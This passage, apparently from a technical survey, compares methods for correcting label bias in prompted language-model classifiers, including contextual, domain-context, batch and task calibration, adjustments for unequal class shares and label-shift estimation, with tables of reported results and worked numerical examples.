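| Empty text | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |

Correcting with any of the placeholders worked better than not correcting, but the gap between the best and worst was about 10 points on SST-2 and 9 on AG News. The ranking also changed with the task. "abc" was 3.3 points better than "N/A" on SST-2 but 7.2 points worse on AG News, so a user without labelled texts can't tell which placeholder will work best.

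Averaging several placeholders seems sensible. On SST-2, the average of three was at least 4.5 points more accurate than any of them alone. Because SST-2 has only two labels, the average always lies between the highest and lowest of the three values, so some placeholders probably set the threshold too high and others too low. The average had a smaller lead on AG News, and that lead is weaker evidence because Zhao and colleagues chose this combination of placeholders for its AG News score.

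Researchers haven't settled on a standard placeholder. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses a single space. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) averages over five inputs, including a space and "Lorem ipsum". *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* uses only "N/A".

Fei and colleagues found direct evidence that "N/A" is biased. They averaged GPT-J's label probabilities over the texts of three balanced sentiment datasets, before and after correction. Correcting with one "N/A" tilted the average slightly further towards Positive, and correcting with a longer string of "N/A"s tilted it more. Correcting with the same number of random English words did not tilt it towards Positive. The correction divides each label's probability by the probability GPT-J gives that label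 on the placeholder. This lowers the label that scored higher on the placeholder, so GPT-J must have scored "N/A" as more negative than a typical review.

The length of the placeholder matters too. Fei and colleagues took the longest and shortest 10% of texts from each of their 24 datasets and corrected GPT-J's scores on them using random English strings of various lengths. Long texts did better with long strings, and short texts with short ones. One plausible reason is that a long text puts more distance between the prompt's examples and the answer slot, which could weaken the examples' effect.

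If so, a single offset is a compromise when a collection mixes short and long texts. DC uses strings of average length, so its offset suits neither the shortest texts nor the longest. BC has the same weakness because it averages over texts of every length.

### Why a pair of placeholders may not be neutral

In a pair task, the prompt has two slots for text. QNLI, for example, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and its labels are "entailment" and "not entailment". CC puts "N/A" in both slots. Zhou and colleagues observed that the model then favoured "entailment", and they suggest this is because the two texts match. CC treats this preference as bias and subtracts it from the model's scores for every real pair. This overcorrects, so the model labels some true entailments "not entailment".

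Zhou and colleagues measured a large drop in accuracy on QNLI and report seeing the lean towards "entailment", but the role of the matching texts is a hypothesis. The direction of the error is also unclear. In the caption to their plot of QNLI scores after CC and DC, they describe the predictions as biased towards entailment, whereas subtracting too much from "entailment" would bias them away from it.

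Matching texts also can't explain why DC failed on QNLI, because its random strings don't match. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model picks up accidental relations among the random words and the prompt's examples.

A simpler explanation, which applies to both methods, is that any pair of texts, even a meaningless one, has some relation, and the task is to classify that relation. Two identical strings have the same meaning and two unrelated strings don't, so a good model shouldn't give the labels equal probability for either pair.

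Suppose an unbiased model gives "entailment" a probability of 80% for two copies of "N/A" and 10% for two random strings. CC would then answer "entailment" only when its probability exceeded 80%, so it would wrongly label a real pair at 60% "not entailment". DC would answer "entailment" whenever the probability exceeded 10%, so it would wrongly label a pair at 20% "entailment". The two methods would make opposite errors even though the model had no bias to correct. This would fit the caption for DC but not for CC.

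Earlier results show that calibration can help despite this problem. In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments, CC raised accuracy in 12 of 16 comparisons on the pair tasks CB and RTE, but the average gain was 5.4 points, compared with about 14 on the four single-text tasks.

Fei and colleagues' results for GPT-J are even more favourable to artificial texts. DC raised macro-F1 on all four entailment datasets, and CC raised it on three. But GPT-J's uncorrected scores on those datasets were only 25 to 43, so a bad correction had little room to lower them.

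### Thirteen tasks on PaLM 2

The main evidence that placeholders fail on pairs is Zhou and colleagues' 2023 comparison on PaLM 2. Only one of their 13 tasks, SST-2, has a single text per input. They put one random example per class in each prompt and repeated each test with five draws of examples. Contextual calibration used Zhao and colleagues' three placeholders, domain-context calibration took its random words from the test texts, and batch calibration averaged over the whole test set.

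The table gives mean accuracy in percent. MNLI is an entailment task, and in WiC the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The last two rows are each from a single run.

| Model and prompt | Task | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | SST-2 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.4 |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | QNLI | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 82.5 |
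| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | MNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | CB | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | WiC | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 61.1 |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | Average of 13 | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 74.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, one example per class | QNLI | 64.7 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 87.9 |
| PaLM 2-L, one example per class | Average of 13 | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 81.1 |
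| PaLM 2-M, one example per class | Average of 13 | 67.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 72.5 |
| PaLM 2-S, no examples | Average of 13 | 63.0 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The three corrections gave nearly the same accuracy on SST-2. On the other 12 tasks, contextual calibration lowered the small model's accuracy on nine and domain-context calibration on seven. Batch calibration raised accuracy on 12 of the 13 tasks and did not change it on the other.

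CC lowered the model's score on QNLI by 24 points, leaving it not far above chance. The standard deviations across draws were between 2 and 4 points, so the drop is far too large to be noise. The averages are less reliable, because nearly a third of BC's average lead over CC on the small model comes from CB, whose test set has only 56 pairs.

Results from the larger models also weaken the case that CC generally fails on pairs of texts. On PaLM 2-L, CC improved 8 of the 12 tasks with multiple texts. It gained 5 points on QNLI, so the placeholder moved the threshold in a useful direction. BC gained 23 points on the same task, so the correction from the placeholder was still far from the best available.

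Without examples in the prompt, BC's average lead over no correction shrank to 1.1 points. BC did worse than no correction on MRPC, QQP and CB, and unequal class sizes are a likely cause. On QNLI, every method scored between 49% and 50%, which is too close to compare them in this setting.

This comparison, including the CC and DC baselines, comes from the paper that introduced BC, which used tasks described as harder than those in earlier work. Choosing such tasks is a reasonable way to expose a weakness, but it makes independent tests especially valuable.

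### Pair tasks on open models

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Task Calibration*, provide the closest replication. They proposed a method of their own, so they had no obvious reason to favour CC, DC or BC over the others. They tested all of them on 13 pair tasks with three instruction-tuned models and no examples in the prompt. The tasks covered entailment, paraphrase and stance detection, which asks whether a text supports or opposes a claim. Averaging their published scores, which are macro-F1 for the five stance tasks and accuracy for the rest, gives:

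| Model | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.3 | 44.4 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 57.3 | 52.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 |

BC had the highest average on every model, though its lead on Mistral was tiny. It was also the most dependable, improving 37 of the 39 combinations of model and task, compared with 26 for CC and 23 for DC.

CC's collapse on QNLI did not recur in Li and colleagues' tests, where CC changed accuracy by +1.0 points on Mistral, +0.6 on Llama-2 and −1.3 on Phi-3. DC's effect varied more, at −2.4, +7.1 and −6.5 points respectively. These tests aren't an exact replication, because they used no examples in the prompt, while the earlier collapse, on PaLM 2-S, occurred with examples. The examples may well affect how a model scores a pair of placeholders.

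However, CC lowered Phi-3's accuracy on MNLI from 58.9% to 36.6% and on CB from 39.3% to 10.7% (6 correct answers out of 56). GPT-2's accuracy on CB fell similarly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. CC can therefore fail severely on pairs, but which tasks are affected depends on the model and prompt.

Li and colleagues also turned four single-text tasks into pair tasks by adding a fixed statement such as "the text expresses hate speech." They tested Mistral and Phi-3 on these tasks. CC did not help in any of the eight comparisons, and on SST-2 it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. DC helped in all eight. It raised Phi-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 77.4% to 89.8%, while BC raised it to 82.7%. These results can't show whether the pair format itself causes CC's failures, because there are no results for the same models and tasks in the single-text format.

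BC doesn't always work better than CC on pairs of texts, either. On the entailment task SNLI, CC helped the base Llama model that Bhatt and Ivanova tested more than BC did.

### Single texts on open models

Placeholders have also failed on single texts, where Zhou and colleagues' SST-2 results suggest little risk. Gundem and colleagues used nine single-text datasets. With eight examples in the prompt, the average macro-F1 scores were:

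| Model | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 47.0 | 53.9 | 50.3 | 60.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 60.8 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 60.2 |

On Llama-2 and Mistral, CC and DC lowered performance by about 7 to 8 points. On Subj, both methods gave every sentence the same label with these two models in all five draws. BC avoided that, but on average it did no better than using the uncalibrated scores.

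BC also scored far below CC and DC on AG News, an easy task. With Qwen2, the scores were 62.1 uncorrected, 82.3 with CC, 86.9 with DC and 65.4 with BC. BC should have done well, since AG News has equal-sized classes and ordinary news vocabulary. Part of the reason might be that Gundem and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than their logarithms.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense got the opposite ranking on AG News with Llama-3.1-8B and five examples. Macro-F1 was 83.8 without correction, 84.0 with CC, 80.6 with DC and 86.9 with BC. BC's gain of 3.1 points is half the uncorrected model's standard deviation of 6.2 across draws. Most of their other datasets have long label names, which cause a separate problem for all three methods.

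Guard models, which flag unsafe requests to a chatbot and unsafe replies from it, provide some indirect evidence for placeholders. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* compares CC, BC and temperature scaling, a standard way of making a model more or less confident. For most models, CC worked best on requests, while temperature scaling was more useful for replies. A guard model often reads a reply together with the request, so this might be another case of placeholders working better on single texts. But the comparison uses expected calibration error, which a method can improve without making the predicted labels more accurate.

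Together, these tests support batch calibration as the safer choice for pairs of texts, but they don't support a fixed ranking of the methods for single texts. Reif and Schwartz found that label bias persisted after calibration with existing methods.

### A separate reference for each pair

Li and colleagues' own method, task calibration, replaces the shared placeholder with parts of the real pair. It scores the pair three times: once complete, once with only the first text and once with only the second. For texts x₁ and x₂, it chooses the label with the largest value of

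p(y | x₁, x₂) × log [ p(y | x₁, x₂)² / ( p(y | x₁) × p(y | x₂) ) ]

The logarithm is positive when the two texts together support a label more strongly than they do separately. Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 60% for the complete pair, 60% for the first text alone and 80% for the second alone. The score for "entailment" is 0.6 × log(0.36/0.48), or −0.17. The score for "not entailment" is 0.4 × log(0.16/0.08), or 0.28, so the answer changes to "not entailment". The second text alone seemed to support entailment, and adding the first text weakened that support.

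The method targets a bias that varies from pair to pair, which no constant correction can remove. Li and colleagues found that over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers on SciTail, an entailment task built from science questions, matched the answer it gave when shown only the second text. They conclude that the model relies too much on one text. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a constant bias towards one label would often give the same answer in both cases.

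Task calibration still outperformed BC by an average of 4.1 points on Mistral, 2.0 on Llama-2 and 3.5 on Phi-3. It needs no batch, but it takes three model calls per pair. Applying BC to all three readings before task calibration raised the average by a further 1.8 points on Llama-2 and 0.8 on Phi-3 but lowered it by 0.5 on Mistral.

Task calibration also introduces errors. Li and colleagues report that it corrected 61% of the original mistakes in their analysis of QNLI, which uses examples from Phi-3, but Phi-3's accuracy on that task rose only from 72.7% to 78.5%. If the 61% refers to Phi-3, task calibration corrected the predictions for about 17% of all pairs and changed about 11% from right to wrong.

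## What if the classes are not equally common?

Batch calibration treats a model's average label scores as pure bias, which is reasonable only if the classes are about equally common. If most of the texts really are positive, part of the average reflects that, and batch calibration removes it along with the bias.

### Subtracting evidence along with bias

Suppose a batch has 90 positive reviews and 10 negative ones, and the model has no bias. It gives 60 of the positive reviews log-odds of +3, the other 30 positive reviews +1, and the negative reviews −2. The usual threshold of zero labels all 100 correctly. Batch calibration replaces it with the average log-odds, which is (60 × 3 + 30 × 1 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 1.9. The 30 positive reviews with log-odds of +1 are now labeled negative, so accuracy falls to 70% and the predicted split goes from 90/10 to 60/40. Averaging probabilities instead of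 log-odds gives a threshold of 1.40 and the same labels.

A user who knows the class shares can correct this. The true odds of Positive are 9 to 1, so lowering the threshold by log 9, or 2.2, moves it to −0.3 and restores 100% accuracy. The shares needn't be exact, because any assumed positive share from 72% to 98% puts the threshold between −2 and +1, where the classifier makes no mistakes. Averaging over equal numbers of examples from each class, as RBCorr does, also works here, giving a threshold of 0.17, but it requires labels.

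Even a model whose confidence perfectly matches its accuracy has this problem. Its average probability for a class equals the true share of that class. BC divides by these averages, so with two classes it answers Positive whenever a text's probability of being positive is above average. If 90% of the texts are positive, BC answers Negative for a review with an 80% chance of being positive. For such a model, this rule maximizes the average of the two classes' accuracies, which may suit someone looking for rare cases, but it lowers overall accuracy.

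### What CC and DC assume about the classes

Contextual calibration doesn't use the batch, so if "N/A" gives a tie in the example above, the threshold stays at zero and accuracy stays at 100%, whatever the mix of reviews. Domain-context calibration is nearly as independent of the mix, but its offset may shift a little because a collection of mostly positive reviews contains more words of praise.

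But ignoring the class shares is not the same as getting them right. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* writes the ideal correction as

corrected probability of y ∝ p(y | x, C) × q(y) / p(y)

Let q(y) be the true share of class y, and p(y) the probability the model assigns to y before it is given the text to classify. Contextual calibration and domain-context calibration both estimate p(y) and assume q(y) is the same for every class.

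Suppose an unbiased model scores the evidence in an ambiguous review as 3 to 1 for Negative. Negative is the better guess if the classes are equally common. If nine reviews in ten are positive, the odds become 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1 for Positive, but CC still predicts Negative. When the classes are unequal, CC and DC leave out a useful adjustment for class frequency, and BC adjusts in the wrong direction.

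In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested CC on five models with no examples in the prompt. CC lowered every model's macro-F1 by 7.6 to 27.0 points on a set of financial news sentences and on HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and normal posts. About 60% of the financial sentences are neutral. An empty placeholder text is arguably neutral too, so CC may have removed a preference for the most common class. But unequal classes can't be the whole explanation, because the classes in TREC are also unequal, and there CC changed macro-F1 by at most 2.7 points for four of the five models.

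### Where batch calibration lost accuracy

In their PaLM 2 experiments, Zhou and colleagues published 52 comparisons between BC and no correction. BC lowered accuracy by more than two points in six of them, all on just four datasets:

| Dataset | PaLM 2-S, no examples | PaLM 2-S, one per class | PaLM 2-M, one per class | PaLM 2-L, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 69.1 → 65.0 | 66.4 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 65.9 | 73.2 → 70.4 |
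| QQP | 60.2 → 56.2 | 63.9 → 71.5 | 66.2 → 75.1 | 82.6 → 79.6 |
| CB | 85.7 → 67.9 | 45.7 → 78.2 | 71.4 → 80.4 | 92.9 → 93.2 |
| BoolQ | 86.5 → 84.0 | 84.0 → 87.8 | 87.4 → 87.3 | 90.0 → 90.1 |

All four have unequal classes. Paraphrases make up about two thirds of MRPC's pairs and just over a third of QQP's. The answer to just over 60% of BoolQ's questions is yes, and CB has very few neutral pairs. On the eight tasks with nearly equal classes (SST-2, MNLI, QNLI, RTE, WiC and the three parts of ANLI), BC never lowered accuracy by more than 0.01 points. The remaining task, COPA, has only 100 questions, and BC lowered accuracy there twice, by 1.0 and 1.6 points.

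Zhou and colleagues don't offer this explanation and didn't vary the class shares, so the link is an inference, but it seems a fairly strong one.

BC also made large gains on the same four datasets, so unequal classes don't always make it harmful. The result probably depends on whether the model's own bias is larger than the error BC adds. PaLM 2-L was already 82.6% accurate on QQP and may have had little bias to remove, while the smaller models had much more room to improve.

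Two results don't fit this account well. BC didn't lower PaLM 2-L's accuracy on CB, where the uncorrected accuracy was even higher. And it lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on QQP with no examples, although the uncorrected accuracy of 60.2% was already below what answering "not a paraphrase" every time would achieve. The largest loss, on CB, is 10 pairs out of 56 in a single run.

QQP also stands out in results from Liusie and colleagues, who applied prior matching to FlanT5-large with equal target shares. It was the only one of the six tasks where the method fell well short of the best possible weights. The other five datasets have classes of equal or nearly equal size.

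### A weaker correction

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a version of BC with adjustable strength, which they call BCL. It chooses the label with the largest value of

log p(y | x, C) − γ × b(y)

A correction strength γ of 0 means no correction, and 1 gives ordinary batch calibration. The batch calibration paper tried values from −5 to 5 and kept the one with the highest accuracy on labelled training texts, 256 for a two-class task and 384 for a three-class one.

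With PaLM 2-S and the same prompts, switching from BC to BCL raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB and from 70.3% to 72.3% on QQP. The average over all 13 tasks rose by one point, from 74.3% to 75.3%, and two thirds of that came from CB, where BCL classified five more pairs correctly. BCL was 0.1 to 1.8 points less accurate than BC on RTE, WiC and the three parts of ANLI. One would expect this if unequal classes are the main reason to change the strength, because when the classes are equally common, full strength is already about right and fitting γ to a limited number of labelled texts mostly adds noise.

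In the batch of 90 positive and 10 negative reviews, any strength from 0 to 0.5 gives 100% accuracy. A strength of 0.5 is equivalent to averaging BC's offset with the offset from a placeholder that gives a tie. Averaging the offsets of BC and CC might therefore reduce the errors caused by unequal classes, without requiring any labels. This seems to be untested, and it would introduce any error from the placeholder.

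With three or more classes, BCL can't weaken the correction for a common class while leaving the others alone, because one strength scales every offset. The labelled texts also need to contain the classes in the same proportions as the texts being classified. If each class has the same number of labelled texts, the search will choose a strength that suits equally common classes.

### Adding back known class shares

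A user with a few hundred randomly chosen labelled texts can simply count the classes. Sometimes no labels are necessary, because records or knowledge of the task give a good idea of the shares. Estienne and colleagues build this into a correction much like BC. They multiply each label's probability by the true share of its class and divide by the model's average probability for that label. The offset becomes

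b(y) = log(average probability of y) − log(true share of y)

If the classes are equally common, the second term is the same for every label and the method reduces to the version of BC that averages probabilities.

The second term can be large. In TREC, 28% of the test questions belong to the class "Description" and 2% to "Abbreviation". Treating the two classes as equally common gives "Abbreviation" an advantage of log 14, or 2.6, over "Description".

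Estienne and colleagues also give an iterative version, which recomputes the offsets until the average probabilities match the class shares exactly. This amounts to Liusie and colleagues' prior matching with unequal targets.

*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) goes further and makes the predicted labels themselves match given shares. If 30% of 100 texts should be positive, exactly 30 get that label. Of all the labelings that match the shares, the method chooses the one with the highest total log-probability. For example, if a model gives two texts probabilities of 60% and 90% for the same class, it would normally assign both to it. If each class should have one text, the method moves the 60% text to the other class.

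Shin and colleagues tested this on four text datasets with BERT, a smaller and older language model, without training it on the tasks. The results depended heavily on how well they knew the shares:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | True shares | Estimated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 74.0 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CivilComments | 48.4 | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| Gender bias | 84.1 | 91.9 | 87.8 |
| HateXplain | 30.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 |

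The last column uses class shares estimated from ten labelled texts per class. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, most of the gain disappeared with these estimates.

The 81.4% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the comments are harmless. If 90% of texts belong to one of two classes, assigning labels at random in those proportions is correct 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Matching the predicted class proportions to the true ones can therefore raise accuracy a lot, even if the model barely distinguishes the classes.

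For multiple-choice questions, the user can make the classes equally common. Shin and colleagues shuffled the answer options so that the correct answer was equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and then required equal shares. On ARC-Challenge, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 36.0% to 45.5%. Shuffling would also satisfy BC's assumption, but it doesn't work for labels such as "spam" and "not spam", whose shares depend on the texts.

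### Estimating the shares without labels

Statisticians have a name for the case where class shares change but the texts within each class stay the same: label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a classifier trained to diagnose a disease that later becomes more or less common. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues published an algorithm that estimates the new shares from unlabelled cases:

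1. Start with the class shares in the training data.
2. Multiply each text's class probabilities by the current estimate of the share divided by the training share, then rescale them to sum to one.
3. Average these new probabilities over all the texts. This is the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The weakness of this algorithm is that it treats the classifier's probabilities as accurate. In the example with 90 positive reviews, its estimate of the share of positive reviews starts at 50%, rises to 80%, 90% and 94%, and eventually reaches 100%. Every review is then labelled Positive, which gives 90% accuracy. The model gave each of the ten negative reviews only an 88% chance of being negative. The algorithm therefore counts them as weak evidence of a negative class, and the many positive reviews outweigh it.

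*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* notes that the probabilities modern neural networks give generally don't match actual frequencies, and recommends correcting the probabilities first, which requires labelled texts. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier has to be reasonably accurate.

A prompted model has no class shares from training for the task, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on a set of unlabelled texts instead. If the average prediction on the new texts is the same, the algorithm changes nothing. It can therefore adjust for a change in class shares since the first set, but it doesn't correct the model's original bias.

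Iqbal and colleagues tested this by resampling their test sets into 50 class mixes. Their main model was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. The algorithm lowered Jev's expected calibration error by 2.7 points on the financial sentences and 1.8 on HateXplain, but had no clear effect on the other three datasets. Starting from the true class shares raised the error of every prompted model on the first two datasets, because the models' probabilities didn't reflect those shares. Running CC first didn't help either, because the algorithm couldn't recover the macro-F1 that CC had lost.

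These gains are small compared with those from using labelled texts. In a broader set of simulated shifts on HateXplain, the algorithm alone reduced Jev's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.254, while correcting the probabilities on labelled texts before applying the algorithm reduced it to 0.071. Calibration error also concerns confidence, so these reductions don't show whether more texts got the right label.

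Another approach, black-box shift estimation, estimates how common each class is from the classifier's known error rates. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of positive texts and 40% of negative texts Positive. If it labels 80% of a new batch Positive, the positive share π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.8, so π is 80%. The calculation divides by the difference between the two rates, here 0.5, so if the batch figure is off by 5 percentage points, π is off by 10. If a strongly biased classifier labels 90% of positive texts and 80% of negative texts Positive, the difference is 0.1 and the same error puts π off by 50 points.

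This sensitivity may help explain a result in *Generative Calibration*, which tested both black-box shift estimation and Saerens and colleagues' algorithm on few-shot classifiers, using texts that the language model had generated. The estimated class shares were so unstable that accuracy fell well below that of the uncorrected model. For few-shot prompts, a rough estimate of the shares from knowledge of the task is probably safer than either method.

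### Small batches, sorted streams and drift

Even when the classes are equally common overall, a single batch may be unbalanced. With two classes, about one in nine random batches of ten texts has at least eight from the same class, so a user who recalculates the offset for every ten texts will sometimes get a poor one. A larger batch makes this less likely, but it doesn't help if the whole collection is unbalanced.

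Han and colleagues tested how the balance of the calibration texts affects accuracy, though for prototypical calibration rather than BC. They calibrated GPT-2 XL with each of nine sets of unlabelled SST-2 texts, which had different shares of positive examples, and did the same for Subj. Balanced sets gave the highest accuracy, but even very unbalanced ones worked better than CC. Prototypical calibration estimates the size of each class's cluster but does not use this estimate when choosing a label, which limits the effect of imbalance. In BC, the size of each class directly affects the average, and nothing corrects for it.

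The order of the texts matters if BC updates its offset as they arrive. Suppose an unbiased model gives 25 positive reviews log-odds of +3 and 25 log-odds of +1, and gives 25 negative reviews −1 and 25 −3. If the reviews arrive in random order, the running average soon settles near zero and nearly every label is right. If all the positive reviews come first, the average is about 2 for the first half of the stream, and the 25 reviews at +1 are labelled Negative. The average then falls towards zero without causing further mistakes, so accuracy is 75%. If BC used only the latest mini-batch, the threshold would drop to about −2 for the negative reviews, the 25 at −1 would also be mislabelled, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

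Texts often come grouped by source, date or customer. Shuffling them first, or calculating the offset only at the end, avoids the problem.

Drift is harder to deal with because the average can change for two reasons. The offset should change with it if new vocabulary makes the model favour a label, but not if the class has become more common. Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after a service outage. If the model's average probability of a complaint rose from 10% to 35%, BC would no longer classify a message with a 20% probability as a complaint, so the bank would miss more complaints.

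BC's running estimate changes slowly, because after 99 mini-batches the next one contributes only 1% of the average. This helps when the class shares drift but hurts when the bias drifts.

A fixed offset may still work reasonably well when the class shares change moderately. Iqbal and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that Jev would answer about 80% of cases, and kept it fixed while they varied the class mix. Jev's average error rate on the cases it answered rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% on the financial sentences and from 3.1% to 3.9% on TREC. This support is indirect because the threshold determines which cases Jev answers, not which label it gives.

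Methods that track the class shares over time exist mainly for images. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* revises its estimate after each new image. *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2026) estimates the shares from a stream of images for CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

Shin and colleagues offer a simpler option for inputs that arrive one at a time. They run their full method on an initial unlabelled set, learn one weight per class from the resulting labels, and then keep the weights fixed. When the class shares were known, the full method improved accuracy on all 17 image datasets tested, while the fixed weights improved it on only nine.

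## Does balancing the predictions restore accuracy?

Users may correct for label bias to get predictions in the right proportions, to make more predictions correct, or to make confidence match accuracy. An offset most directly changes the proportions, and users generally hope that accuracy will improve as a result.

With two classes, the share of texts that a classifier labels Positive limits its accuracy. If that share is p and the true share is π, accuracy is at most 1 − |p − π|. On a balanced test, a classifier that answers Positive 90% of the time can be at most 60% accurate, because at least 40% of the texts are negative ones that it labels Positive. Changing the predicted shares to 50/50 raises the limit to 100%, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since labeling texts by coin toss also gives 50/50 shares on average and is only 50% accurate.

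Accuracy alone doesn't show why a classifier failed. A collapsed classifier scores no better than guessing on a balanced test, but it may still rank the texts well and need only a better threshold.

### Forty-five collapsed classifiers

Guo and Yuan's October 2026 experiment on label collapse measured both balance and accuracy. It tested five models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and three diffusion models) on texts from SST-2 and from XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests to chatbots. Each condition (one combination of model, label names and prompt) had 200 texts, half from each class. A classifier counted as collapsed if it gave one label to at least 80% of the texts and was at most 60% accurate.

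Some of the 20 pairs of label names had nothing to do with the task. With "circle" and "square" as labels and eight examples in the prompt, all five models answered "circle" every time, while "strong" and "weak" worked in every model. "Positive" and "negative" fit the task but still failed in four of the five. Llama-3 answered "positive" for 91% of the reviews and was about 50% accurate, whereas GPT-3 had scored above 95% on SST-2 in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The experiment used one template and one pool of examples per label pair, which may have made the task unusually hard, so it is more useful as a stress test of the corrections than as an estimate of how often classifiers collapse.

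With eight examples in the prompt, 45 classifiers collapsed and 41 stayed healthy. In 38 of the 45, one label got at least 95% of the predictions. The table shows how many classifiers each correction repaired. The query-conditional score is a variant of Holtzman and colleagues' method that subtracts the log-odds for the same text with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Collapsed | Repaired by CC | Repaired by query-conditional score | Rebalanced by BC |
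|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base (diffusion) | 14 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| iLLaDA-8B-Base (diffusion) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct (diffusion) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 45 | 16 | 4 | 45 |

DC also repaired 16, including 15 that CC repaired, so random words from the task worked no better than "N/A" here. CC repaired 10 of 19 on the two ordinary language models but only 6 of 26 on the diffusion models. The query-conditional score probably did so badly because it can't detect bias that comes from the examples and because it subtracts some of the evidence in the text.

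BC restored accuracy in 36 of the 45, and 25 of those reached at least 89%. In Guo and Yuan's main analysis of CC, a repair only requires each label to get more than 20% of the predictions, so CC's 16 repairs should be compared with BC's 45 rather than its 36.

BC balanced the predictions of all 45 classifiers, but this is less informative than its accuracy results. The average score always lies between the lowest and highest, so unless a few texts have extreme scores, a good part of the batch falls on each side of it. BC would usually balance random numbers too. Guo and Yuan take the balance in all 45 classifiers as a sign that the bias is a single shift shared by every text, but the 36 classifiers that became accurate are much better evidence for this.

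### Why nine stayed wrong

In the other nine classifiers, the scores contained no useful information about the right answer after BC removed the average. For example, suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all have log-odds between +4 and +6, with the same distribution in both classes. The uncorrected classifier labels every review Positive and is 50% accurate. BC moves the threshold to +5, so the classifier labels half the reviews in each class Negative. The predictions are balanced, but accuracy is still 50%, and no other threshold would do better.

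Balanced predictions could mislead a user who has no labelled texts. Before the correction, the user can see from a long list of identical answers that the classifier has failed. Afterwards the output looks normal, even if the classifier is only guessing. A few dozen labelled texts would be enough to show whether it is highly accurate.

For eight of the nine, none of the other corrections worked either. A placeholder did rebalance the predictions in the ninth case, Llama-3 with the labels "ancient" and "modern". Guo and Yuan left this label pair out of some comparisons because its results had changed between versions of the experiment.

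### How much of the lean a placeholder shows

Whether CC worked depended on how much of the lean appeared on the placeholders. Guo and Yuan measured this with the prior share, the size of the log-odds on the placeholders divided by the size of the average log-odds on real texts. If the real texts average +5 and the placeholders +2, the prior share is 0.4. CC then subtracts 2 and leaves an average of +3, so most texts probably still get the favoured label. If the placeholders average +4.5, the prior share is 0.9 and CC leaves an average of only +0.5.

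Among the 38 most severe collapses, contextual calibration (CC) repaired none of the 18 with a prior share below 0.55, but four of the five with a share of 0.8 or more. Results were mixed for the 15 in between. In every case the model favoured the same label on the placeholders as on the real texts, so CC corrected in the right direction but often not far enough.

This relation follows partly from the arithmetic, because any label bias that the placeholders don't capture stays in the scores. It can still be used without labels to predict whether CC will work. However, this requires scoring a batch of real texts, and a user who has done that could use BC instead.

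The prior share depends on the model as well as the label names. For "circle" and "square", it was 0.95 in Llama-3, and CC reduced the share of "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. In Qwen3.5 it was 0.80, and CC left the share of "circle" answers at 100%. Adding examples could also undo the correction. With "positive" and "negative", CC kept LLaDA-8B-Base's answers nearly balanced with up to 16 examples, but with 24 the corrected classifier answered "positive" every time.

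### Healthy classifiers and new label names

A correction can also damage a classifier that was working. Of the 41 healthy ones, CC broke two and the query-conditional score broke five.

Guo and Yuan then tried three new pairs of label names: "new" and "old", "valid" and "invalid", and "moral" and "immoral". They tested each pair on the five models with 4 to 30 examples, which gave 405 conditions. The classifier collapsed in 298 of them. BC rebalanced all 298 without damaging any healthy classifier. It raised accuracy to at least 70% in 207 of the 298 (69%), whereas in the first test it restored accuracy in 80% of collapsed classifiers. The 298 cases are far from independent, since they come from only 15 combinations of model and label pair.

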